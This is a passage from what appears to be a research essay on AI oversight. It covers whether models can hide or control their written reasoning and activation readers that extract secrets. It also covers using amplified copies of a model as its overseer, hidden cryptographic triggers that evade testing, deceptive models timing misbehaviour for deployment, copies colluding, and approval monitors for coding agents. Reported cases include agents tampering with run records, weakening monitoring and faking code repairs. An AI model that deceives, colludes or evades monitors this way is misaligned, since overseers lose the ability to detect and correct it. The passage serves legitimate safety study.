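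The evidence on whether models can control their written reasoning has shifted within the year. In March 2026 OpenAI gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid certain keywords or use only lowercase letters. The models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, but still didn't follow it. Models complied less often when they reasoned for longer and after reinforcement learning, which cut one small open model's compliance rate by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

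By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the effect may depend on the model and on what the training rewards. But we can't count on further training to keep control low. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still conclude that together they suggest models are becoming harder to monitor through their reasoning.

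AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models would do this in ordinary use, without such instructions. Some results hint that models respond to being watched. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

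The most informative cases may come from OpenAI, whose agents sometimes tried to tamper with records of their runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning stayed transparent in those cases, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that an agent had succeeded in tampering with its reasoning. Written reasoning was therefore still informative when an overseer most needs it, although OpenAI reported a marked drop in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

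*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a technical report from AISI, finds that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that training can change a model's reasoning even if the developer never rewards the reasoning directly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final output, so training the output to look good may make the reasoning look good too. Training a model directly against an overseer that reads its reasoning would add to the pressure on the reasoning to look good.

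### Language models that read activations

Activations could show an overseer what a model computes but never writes. Each probe in the experiments on flawed programs answered one fixed question, but a language model that reads activations can accept questions in ordinary words, such as whether the payroll agent expects the reviewer to look inside the function. Researchers call this task LatentQA, question answering about a network's internal (latent) state.

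Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built such readers from copies of the models they wanted to read. They first run the overseen model on a text and save its activations, each a long list of numbers **v**, for some of the words. Then they give the copy, called the oracle, a question with a placeholder symbol for every saved list. After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved list to the oracle's own activations **h** at the matching placeholder:

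**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v**/‖**v**‖.

Here ‖**v**‖ is the length of **v**. Dividing by it and multiplying by ‖**h**‖ scales the saved activations to the size of the oracle's own, so that they are neither too small to affect the answer nor so large that they overwhelm the question. The oracle then answers in text.

An untrained copy does this badly, so the researchers fine-tuned it on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the overseen model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the copy had to predict the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. These examples need no human labels, so the supply is almost unlimited. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

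Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. Another model followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified these 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent. The oracle had not been trained on activations from such models, so it had learned something fairly general. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only ordinary text did better.

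These results are impressive research, but they are a poor basis for an acceptability score. An overseer that gets the secret word wrong four times out of five can suggest where to look, but its answer alone isn't enough to justify blocking a payroll change. The test models were also easier cases than real models, because each had learned a single unusual behaviour.

Predictive concept decoders make the reader's answers easier to check. In Huang, Choi and colleagues' *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), an encoder describes the activations at each word using only the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder, again a copy of the overseen model with some extra training, receives those concepts and a question, but never the activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions. The researchers first trained both parts together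 to predict the next 16 tokens of web text from the concepts active in the previous 16, then fine-tuned the decoder to answer questions. On questions about what the model assumed about a user's age and gender, the decoder eventually did as well as a reader with access to all the activations.

A person who doubts the decoder's answer can look up the concepts behind it. When the overseen model refused a harmful request, it typically gave the user's safety as its reason. The decoder gave legal liability instead, and concepts related to liability were active. An overseer would want to find this kind of mismatch between stated and actual reasons, but the active concepts don't prove that liability caused the refusal. To show that, someone would have to suppress those concepts and see whether the model still refused, just as experimenters edit written reasoning. The concepts can also be hard to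 interpret. In one example, the model had been told that its user had "male-pattern" traits, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

### Why a fluent answer may be false

An activation reader is a language model, so it can write a plausible answer even when the activations don't support one. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often guessed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) used better training data and activations from several layers, which reduced both invented details and answers too vague to be wrong. The improved oracles still often invented details.

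Some of the errors come from reading only an oracle's yes-or-no answers and ignoring the probabilities behind them. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, one oracle was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, because it tended to say "No" to everything. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a sycophantic case than for an ordinary one 83 per cent of the time. A developer could use those probabilities as a score, but would need labelled cases to find the right threshold.

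Asking repeatedly also helps. On the secret-word task, one oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3 per cent of the remaining answers were right. But only 19.4 per cent of cases remained, so the filter discarded more than half of the correct answers. An investigator who wants a few solid leads may accept that loss, but it may be a problem for an overseer that has to score every change.

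Even a correct answer may have nothing to do with the model's internal state. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so a model that reads them can reconstruct the text and answer from that. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with questions such as which currency a country uses. A version of a Llama model that read activations and a version that got only the original text were both right 64 per cent of the time. With a Ministral model, the text-only version did better, by 68 to 61 per cent. An overseer that answers from reconstructed text adds nothing to one that reads the payroll agent's actions and reasoning, and it costs more to run.

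The reader may also answer from its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues gave the reader facts that the overseen model lacked, it used them to make up answers about that model. This is a particular danger in oversight, because a reader that knows about fake repairs might attribute the idea to an agent that had only misread the specification. Testers can guard against both problems by asking questions whose answers appear neither in the text nor in the reader's training. Karvonen and colleagues did this with invented people whose favourite foods and sports only the overseen model had learned. The oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time for open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. They scored much higher on easier tests, but an untrained reader scored only roughly 5 per cent on this one, so the oracles were extracting some real information.

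So far, the best reader for a model's activations is usually a copy of the same model. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it got none of the currency questions right, while Llama reading its own activations got 79 per cent. Ministral scored no higher than 20 per cent on any of the six kinds of question.

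## Using an amplified copy of the overseen model as its overseer

A copy also has an advantage in knowledge. If the payroll agent picked up an obscure tax rule in training, a weaker overseer may never have learned that rule and could approve a change that violates it. A copy of the agent has the same weights, so it can draw on the same rule. With more time, more helpers or better tools, the copy should have at least the original's knowledge and be able to work out more. Christiano and Hubinger built their scheme for judging acceptability on this idea. They write *M* for the overseen model and Amp(*M*) for its amplified version, which acts as the overseer.

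### A person with three copies

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines Amp(*M*) as a procedure in which a person answers a question with access to *M*. Suppose the firm gives a programmer ten minutes and three copies of the payroll agent to decide whether the agent's change, "fixed rounding error", is acceptable.

The programmer shows the first copy only the new function and asks what it returns for a salary of 2,750, which isn't in the tests. The copy answers that the function returns nothing, because it holds figures for only three salaries. The second copy gets the change and its description, and is asked to name the line that does the rounding, but can't find one. The third copy reads the agent's chain of thought and is asked to quote anything about how a reviewer would see the change. It quotes the sentence saying the reviewer probably won't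 look inside the function. The programmer runs the function on 2,750, finds the quoted sentence in the chain of thought and gives a score of 0.02.

The programmer could confirm all this quickly because each copy pointed to something specific. If the third copy had instead replied that the reasoning contained nothing about reviewers, the programmer would have had to read the whole chain of thought to confirm it.

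A developer can also repeat the process through imitative amplification, training *M* to give directly the answers that Amp(*M*) reaches with its copies, then amplifying the improved model in the same way. If the imitation were perfect and the person always used three copies, an answer from Amp(*M*) after five rounds of training would draw on the work of 364 people (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243). Christiano calls the endpoint, a vast tree of people consulting one another, HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

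The strength of this overseer depends on whether people can split the job into parts. The payroll question is easy to split, but a thirty-year pension plan may not be. The plan's flaw could lie in how its assumptions about wages and lifespans combine, and a copy that checks one assumption at a time would find nothing wrong. Hubinger raises a similar doubt about problems that people solve through sudden insight.

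### What amplification costs

A developer can also amplify a model by letting one copy reason for longer, taking a vote among many verdicts, giving the copy tools, or having two copies argue opposite sides in front of a person. Longer reasoning adds computation and delay. A vote among *k* verdicts takes *k* times as much computation as one verdict. If each verdict were right 80 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 89.6 per cent of the time and a majority of five 94.2 per cent. But copies of one model don't make independent errors. If a misconception makes every copy wrong in 10 per cent of cases, voting can't raise accuracy above 90 per cent.

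Tools are often a more efficient way to check the agent's work. Running the payroll function on a thousand invented salaries takes seconds, and the result doesn't depend on how any copy assesses the code. But a test run can't show what the agent predicted its reviewer would conclude.

The person's time is probably the most expensive part of Amp(*M*). At the company that He and colleagues followed, each developer came to merge about 44 pull requests a month. Spending ten minutes of human attention on each request would take more than seven hours per developer per month. Hubinger suggests letting *M* stand in for the person on a fixed share of the questions, or more often when *M* is confident, and considers the result effectively the same procedure. This saves a lot of time, but on those questions it removes the only part of Amp(*M*) that doesn't run on *M*'s weights.

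### Describing a failure instead of producing it

Amp(*M*) could score changes one at a time like any other overseer, but Christiano and Hubinger wanted it to judge the whole model, including how the model would behave on inputs nobody has tried. Adversarial training, which Redwood used on its classifier, partly does this by searching for inputs on which a model fails, but there are inputs that no adversary can construct.

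Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. Nobody has published its two prime factors. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, the largest such number anyone had publicly factored by December 2026 was RSA-896. The site estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that recent AI research in cryptography didn't break RSA-2048.

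A model could behave well until its input contains the two factors of a particular number that is too large to factor in practice, and then behave badly. The model can recognise the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to produce that input. The adversary therefore can't trigger the bad behaviour, even if it understands the model perfectly. As a result, training never penalises that behaviour, which appears only after someone publishes the factors.

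The same problem arises with any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adds a harder case, in which the trigger is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The factors of RSA-2048 certainly exist, but when Hubinger wrote, nobody knew whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis did, so an adversary couldn't even have shown that the trigger was possible. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, in 17 million lines of the proof language Lean. A model with this trigger could have passed years of tests before encountering it in ordinary use.

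Christiano's solution, relaxed adversarial training, is named for how it relaxes the adversary's task. The adversary only has to describe a situation in which the model would behave unacceptably. For example, it can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input and treats it as a condition, α, that a real input may or may not meet.

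Christiano set two requirements for the permitted descriptions. Behaving acceptably under all of them should be easy enough for the model, and if the model behaves unacceptably under one, the adversary should easily find that description. These requirements rule out a description such as "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone", because it assumes the failure, so no model could pass.

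In the simplest version, Amp(*M*) plays both parts. It first names a description under which *M* is particularly likely to act unacceptably, then judges whether *M* really is unacceptable there. If so, *M* gets a penalty of 1. This treats a freak event and an everyday situation alike, so Hubinger weighted each description by how likely it is to occur:

P(*M* acts unacceptably in deployment) ≈ max over α of P(α occurs in deployment) × P(*M* acts unacceptably, given α).

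Amp(*M*) estimates both probabilities for the description the adversary proposes. The penalty is the product of these estimates, and training reduces it along with the model's ordinary loss.

Suppose the adversary proposes the description "the tests cover at most three cases and two honest fixes have failed". Amp(*M*) estimates that 2 per cent of jobs fit it and that the agent would fake 30 per cent of those repairs, so the penalty is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. The description "payday is less than an hour away" fits 0.1 per cent of jobs, so even if the agent faked 90 per cent of those repairs, the product would be 0.0009. The adversary should therefore concentrate on the first description until training has brought its product below 0.0009.

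The formula underestimates the probability of an unacceptable act unless a single description α covers every failure. Each product is the probability that α occurs *and* the model acts unacceptably, which can't exceed the total probability of an unacceptable act. In the payroll example, if no job fits both descriptions, the true probability is at least 0.0069.

A reader pointed out that the description "any input at all" also covers every failure. That description makes the formula exact, but the adversary then seems unnecessary because Amp(*M*) could just estimate the overall probability of failure. Hubinger gave two reasons for keeping the adversary. A narrow description gives the overseer something definite to check, and a developer can train the adversary by rewarding it for descriptions under which failure is likely.

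Amp(*M*) still has to estimate what *M* would do if given factors that nobody can provide. Hubinger hoped that a condition would affect *M*'s behaviour only if *M* could detect it, and that Amp(*M*) would have all the information *M* has about such conditions. A deceptive model must contain its own trigger, so an overseer with good enough tools might read the trigger from the network. But the network could implement the trigger in scrambled form, and in general, determining whether two scrambled circuits do the same thing takes enormous computation.

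Another suggestion was to let the adversary alter the model's internals, for example by making the model act as if it had already seen the factors. Latent adversarial training is similar in that an adversary disturbs a network's internal activations during training. An adversary with this power doesn't need the factors, but it might raise false alarms, because an honest model that can predict how a hostile opponent would act contains machinery that could look malicious after a small change.

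### What clean tests can show

Ordinary testing can't rule out a hidden trigger. Even if a model can't tell tests from real use and fails only at random, the chance that it fails at least once in *n* tasks after *m* tests without a failure is *n*/(*m* + *n* + 1).

If a disaster requires two or more failures, its probability is roughly the square of the probability of at least one failure. After a million clean tests, the risk over 10,000 tasks is then about 0.01 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* finds the same pattern in numerical experiments, and a much lower risk still if the failures must be consecutive. Systems that can survive a single failure are therefore much easier to certify by testing.

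A deceptive model that can't recognise a test might misbehave at random, hoping to do so only in real use. Let *q* be its chance of behaving on each task. It succeeds if it behaves in all *m* tests and then misbehaves at least once in *n* real tasks, which has probability *q*^*m*(1 − *q*^*n*). This probability is highest when *q*^*n* = *m*/(*m* + *n*), so a model that chooses this *q* and survives testing misbehaves in use with probability *n*/(*m* + *n*), almost the same as for random failure. With a million tests and 10,000 real tasks, that is about 1 per cent, and the model would misbehave during testing 63 per cent of the time.

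So a gambling model is hardly more dangerous than an unreliable one, as long as tests and real use look identical. With the RSA trigger, they don't. Tolerating a few failures doesn't help much against the trigger either, because the model can fail any number of times once it has appeared.

### If the overseen model is already deceptive

When Amp(*M*) is the overseer, copies of *M* oversee *M*. If *M* is deceptive, its copies may be too, and they could propose harmless descriptions and report low probabilities. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses the term "recursion problem" for the possibility that a bad *M* makes a bad Amp(*M*).

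How serious this is depends on why *M* misbehaves. The payroll agent faked its repair because its honest attempts had failed and the fake would pass. A copy that only has to review the change gains nothing by hiding the fake, so it may well report the fake. A model with a lasting goal that its developers would reject is more dangerous, because its copies share that goal and so have a reason to protect one another.

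A copy is also an unusually predictable overseer for *M*. Before submitting a change, *M* can check whether it would flag such a change itself, and misbehave only when it wouldn't. Hubinger counts a model that uses its own version of the overseer's standard this way among the hard cases. He thought a record of how *M* had acquired that standard would help the overseer.

He addresses the recursion problem by having an earlier, trusted version, *Mᵢ*, do the judging. Let *r* be the smallest number of training steps after which a later version could deceive Amp(*Mᵢ*). The developer trains for *r* − 1 steps, saves every version and has Amp(*Mᵢ*) inspect them. If *r* is 1,001, there are 1,000 new versions, but Amp(*Mᵢ*) needs only about ten inspections to find where unacceptable behaviour began. It checks a version halfway through, then one halfway through the part that must contain the change,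 and so on. The developer returns to the version just before the change and retrains from there to fix the problem. If the inspections find no problem, the newest version can become the trusted judge.

The method only has to work for the models that training passes through, so the starting point matters. Hubinger thought people would probably have to be part of Amp(*M*), at least in the beginning. They can check a weak early model fairly thoroughly and hand over oversight gradually.

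The halving search assumes that a model which becomes unacceptable stays that way. If version 400 turned deceptive and version 450 turned back, an inspection of version 500 would miss it. A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows *r*. A developer who guesses too high gives the model time to learn to deceive its judge, and the inspections will find nothing wrong. Mistakes can also accumulate. If each handover to a new judge has an independent 1 per cent chance of approving a deceptive model, the chance that 100 handovers all avoid this error is 37 per cent.

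Using an older copy as the judge also loses some of the advantage of using a copy. The payroll agent may have learned the obscure tax rule after *Mᵢ*, in which case the people, tools and extra reasoning in Amp(*Mᵢ*) have to make up for the missing knowledge. Hubinger adds that even a stronger overseer could fail to catch a deceptive model if hiding deception is easier than finding it. He expected which is easier to depend heavily on the overseer's tools for looking inside the network.

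### What an honest overseer still has to do

Even if Amp(*M*) is honest, it may be unable to turn an unacceptable model into an acceptable one. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls this the oversight problem. Let ε be the highest tolerable chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment. Four conditions have to hold:

1. If Amp(*M*) puts the chance below ε, it really is below ε.
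2. If a model's chance is above ε, there is some description that will convince Amp(*M*) of this.
3. The adversary can find such a description without great difficulty.
4. There is a model, not too hard to find, whose chance Amp(*M*) confidently puts below ε.

The first condition requires a clear standard of acceptability and good calibration. Calibration is difficult because Amp(*M*) has to estimate how often each situation will arise in real use. If *M* needs this information too, *M* could use it to distinguish real use from tests. Hubinger thought the estimates could be quite rough, provided they weren't so vague that no model could get a low score.

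The overseer doesn't need proof that a model is bad to reject it, which makes finding bad models easier. Amp(*M*) should start out highly uncertain about a model and stay uncertain unless it can see enough of the model's workings to know that it would have noticed a problem. If a payroll agent is opaque, for example, a plausible account of how the agent might fail is enough reason for Amp(*M*) to withhold approval.

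That same caution makes the fourth condition the hardest to meet. A good model must be open enough for the overseer to become confident in it and also competitive with less open models. If no such model exists, Amp(*M*) will reject everything, and a developer under commercial pressure will probably stop using the overseer.

Having the same weights as *M* doesn't solve this, because most of the questions concern *M*'s internal structure, and a network may know as little about its own weights as people know about their neurons. Hubinger concluded that Amp(*M*) has to know more about *M* than *M* does. Certifying a network takes more than knowing "at least what *M* knows", which is enough for spotting a broken tax rule.

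Hubinger hoped to get the extra knowledge by inspecting networks, training them to be easier to inspect, and designing them with separate parts. If a network kept its objective apart from its knowledge and planning, the overseer could examine the objective closely and check only that the other parts didn't favour any particular goal. An early reader doubted that intelligent systems would divide into such separate parts. Current language models somewhat support that doubt, since developers don't build them with a separate part for the objective.

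Giving a model more time to think could also make it deceptive, since a model may be honest only because it hasn't yet worked out what it could gain by deception. The overseer then has to judge both how *M* acts now and how it would act after more thought or with more information. Amp(*M*) is built from copies of *M* that have these advantages, so the overseer could become deceptive before *M* does.

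### Periodic checks and training on the check

Hubinger compares two ways of using Amp(*M*) during training. With intermittent oversight, the developer trains *M* for a while, then has Amp(*M*) inspect it for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour. Relaxed adversarial training instead includes the overseer's estimate in *M*'s training signal throughout.

If the overseer checks *M* only periodically, *M* could become deceptive soon after one check and have until the next to learn to hide it. The overseer may then have to catch a model that is already trying to trick it. Continuous training could steer *M* away from deception before it starts, especially if the overseer checks a simpler property such as myopia. However, training might overfit by finding a network that satisfies the overseer without having the property the overseer is looking for.

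One reader pressed this objection, arguing that if training on the check didn't produce an acceptable model, it would produce one whose bad behaviour was harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern, but replied that the check has to work only while the model is still honest. During that period the developer faces ordinary overfitting, which he thought solvable, rather than a model trying to deceive the overseer. This reply is weaker for a fine-tuned model, which may already be deceptive when the oversight begins.

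Periodic checks also require fewer evaluations. In a training run of 100,000 steps, a check every 1,000 steps takes 100 inspections, whereas a penalty at every step takes 100,000 estimates. But ordinary training might never produce a network open enough to pass a periodic check, and training directly on the check makes a pass more likely. That helps only if the training makes the network more open, rather than just better at passing.

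The developer also has to choose what else *M* learns from. In approval-based amplification, *M* learns to win the approval of Amp(*M*) instead of imitating its answers. This could make *M* more useful, because people can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had. Hubinger warns that it also directly rewards *M* for fooling the person in Amp(*M*), which could make *M* hide more from the same person during oversight. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training a model for approval made people accept more wrong answers, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

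### Estimating failures from the weights

Relaxed adversarial training relies on Amp(*M*)'s judgment for the probabilities in its penalty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to calculate such probabilities instead. Its method would estimate the chance of catastrophic failure from the network's weights and training history, without needing an input on which the model fails. The developer would then train the model to lower this estimate. No copy of the model would have to evaluate it, so the recursion problem wouldn't arise in the same form.

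ARC's main rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Its example uses the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. If someone works out 1,000 of these values and they add up to 40, ordinary sampling assumes that the rest are similar and estimates the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. ARC's method starts by assuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values are unrelated to one another, then corrects only the 1,000 known values. Its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The assumption behind sampling fails for the RSA-2048 model, because its thousands of good answers are no evidence of how it behaves on the one input that matters.

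ARC has an algorithm of this kind for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. It estimates a network's average output on random inputs and, on average over networks with random weights, does so more efficiently than running the network on many samples. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares methods for estimating the probability of a rare event in transformers, but the event is only that the model picks a particular token, which is far from estimating whether an agent will ever deceive its employer.

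Trained networks aren't random, so the estimate also has to account for the structure that training creates. ARC acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step. It has also spent little time defining what behaviour to reward.

The reason for an overseer to watch the whole training process also applies to Amp(*M*). Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical inspection of its code reveals more than running it would. If a network could contain a trigger hidden this way, an honest overseer with excellent tools might still miss it in the finished weights. Watching training would let the overseer see the trigger form.

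### Shared errors and self-preference

Even without deception, a copy may judge its original badly because both make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) compared models by how much their mistakes overlap, adjusting for chance because accurate models often agree anyway. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 95 per cent, they are 72 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, since (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.72.

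Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and a copy is the extreme case of similarity. They also found that when a strong model learned from a weaker one's labels, much of the benefit came from the two models having different knowledge, which copies lack. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable, so a developer who chooses a different brand of model as overseer may get less independence than the change suggests.

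An overseer's bias towards work like its own matters more because that work is not always good. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from the group's own work, and none met its standard for employees. This bias would make the overseer a poor choice for deciding whether a person or a copy of itself had done the better repair.

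These results are about quality, and they matter less for acceptability. If the payroll agent and its copy share a false belief about a rounding rule, the copy will miss the resulting error, but the error is acceptable because the agent made it in good faith. If the agent deliberately fakes a repair, it knows what makes the repair fake, and the copy should know too. The danger in that case is that the copy won't report it.

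Shared errors do most damage when *M* breaks the standard without detecting it. Suppose the agent has learned in training to treat "updated function to satisfy tests" as a normal description of hard-coded figures. A copy would accept that description too, while a model with different training might flag that it omits the three salaries. Similarly, if the agent overlooked the effect on the pension program when it renamed a database column, a copy may overlook it too unless specifically prompted to consider it.

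### A copy or a different model

A different model is less likely to share the overseen model's hidden goal or odd habits, but it may have less knowledge. It is also likely to be worse at reading *M*'s activations, just as Llama and Ministral were worse at reading each other's activations than their own. A small specialised overseer may be excellent at the task it was built for and still miss the broken tax rule.

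A developer could weigh these with a rough calculation. Suppose a copy catches 95 per cent of faked repairs when it is willing to report them and none when it isn't, while a different model catches 70 per cent in either case. If *u* is the chance that the copy is unwilling, the copy catches 95 × (1 − *u*) per cent on average, so it is better only if *u* is below about 26 per cent. For ordinary shortcuts by today's coding agents, *u* may well be that low. But the average doesn't account for how much harm each miss does, and the copy fails completely when the overseen model has a lasting hidden goal, which is when a missed warning could do the most harm.

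Using several overseers can reduce this risk if they fail for different reasons. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses requiring several models to agree on an output, so that one good model is enough to block a bad output. If three independently trained models each have an 80 per cent chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 99.2 per cent, but with three copies of one model it remains 80 per cent. Training extra models is expensive, though, and giving each one a veto adds false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 5 per cent of acceptable changes, independently of the others, together they block about 14 per cent. The overlap that Goel and colleagues found would also bring the chance of having at least one good model below 99.2 per cent.

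A copy seems better suited to finding problems than to ruling them out. If it reports that the agent fakes repairs when there are only three tests, a programmer can set up that situation and check. No comparable experiment can confirm a report that the agent has no hidden trigger, so the programmer has to decide how far to trust the copy. A developer can therefore use a copy as the adversary, where its knowledge of *M* is most valuable, and require approval from a trusted earlier version, a differently trained model or a person with tools before treating the agent as acceptable.

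## Using the score to block outputs or to train the model

A developer can use an acceptability score to block actions or to train the model that proposes them. The overseer's errors can do more lasting damage if the developer uses the score for training.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Blocking requires a threshold, and almost any threshold lets some unacceptable actions through and stops some acceptable ones. Suppose a firm's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are unacceptable. The overseer catches 95 per cent of the unacceptable actions and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It raises about 5,100 flags, and fewer than one in fifty is correct, even though its error rates look low. At five minutes a flag, reviewers would need about 425 hours to find the 95 unacceptable actions, and the other five would never be flagged.

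A lower threshold might catch 80 per cent of bad actions and wrongly flag only 0.05 per cent of acceptable ones. Reviewers would then get 580 flags, about one in seven of them correct, but 20 bad actions would get through. To catch 95 per cent of bad actions with half its flags correct, the overseer could wrongly flag only about 95 acceptable actions in the million, or less than 0.01 per cent.

If the score *s* is calibrated, the firm can work out the threshold from its costs. Let *H* be the cost of letting an unacceptable action through and *C* the cost of stopping an acceptable one. Letting an action through costs (1 − *s*)*H* on average and stopping it costs *sC*, so the firm should let it through only if

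*s* > *H*/(*H* + *C*).

The payroll firm's threshold of 0.9 makes sense if a fake repair is nine times as bad as a needless delay. If a missed failure is a million times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is about 0.999999, and nobody has enough test cases to check an overseer's calibration at that level.

### A limit that adjusts itself

A developer can rely less on calibration by making the system stricter after each failure. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a method of this kind with a formal guarantee. At each step the agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility *U*(*a*). One of them is a cautious baseline *a*₀, such as doing nothing. Several overseers score every action, and an action's penalty is the total difference between their scores for it and for the baseline:

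Δ(*a*) = Σ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|.

The system takes the action with the highest *U*(*a*) − λΔ(*a*), so a larger λ makes it more cautious. It then observes a loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action was unacceptable and 0 if not, and updates λ:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − *r*),

where *r* is the failure rate the developer will tolerate and η sets the size of the steps.

Suppose *r* is 0.05 and η is 0.3. A failure raises λ by 0.285, and each acceptable action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 acceptable actions cancel one failure. If more than one action in 20 fails, λ keeps rising until the system uses only the baseline, which by assumption never fails.

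The guarantee is that the average loss over the first *T* actions is at most

*r* + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*T*,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is the value at which the baseline always wins. If λ̄ − λ₀ is 3 and η is 0.3, the second term is 11/*T*. That allows 3.7 percentage points above the target after 300 actions and 0.11 after 10,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It also holds with poor overseers, but the system may then need a much larger λ, so it takes longer to settle and falls back on the baseline more often.

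The guarantee depends on some strong assumptions. A safe baseline must always be available, the overseers must score every other action at least slightly differently from it, and someone must find out whether each action was unacceptable. Overman and Bayati show that limited delays and random errors in this feedback do little damage, but unnoticed failures are worse. If the payroll firm discovers only half of its fake repairs, λ responds to only half of the failures, and the true failure rate can settle at twice the target. The method also controls an average, so it can't guarantee Christiano's "never", and Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

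The test used 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each, and about half the time it had a secret instruction to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches using ten calls, and the least thorough patch served as the baseline. Always taking the most thorough patch solved 29.0 per cent of the issues but let a sabotaged patch through 55.0 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent target, the system let a sabotaged patch through 5.0 per cent of the time and solved 14.3 per cent of the issues, compared with 12.0 per cent for always taking the baseline.

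The method hit its target, but compared with the baseline it solved seven more issues and let through 15 sabotaged patches. Few firms would accept that trade-off. Better overseers would have improved the trade-off by letting through more of the sound, thorough patches. The trade-off was better in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a 15 per cent target, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent and the agent's game reward stayed about the same, probably because behaving well rarely meant giving up reward.

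### Approval models in use

Anthropic and OpenAI now use overseers to approve some of their coding agents' actions. Previously, users had to approve these actions themselves, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93 per cent of the requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast first stage outputs only whether to block an action, and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding whether to block it.

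On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions, which raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

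In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the overseer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, lets an agent work freely inside a sandbox but requires a second agent's approval for actions outside it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to review and the reviewer refused seven. The working agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

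The companies tested their overseers on different material, so the miss rates in this table don't rank them.

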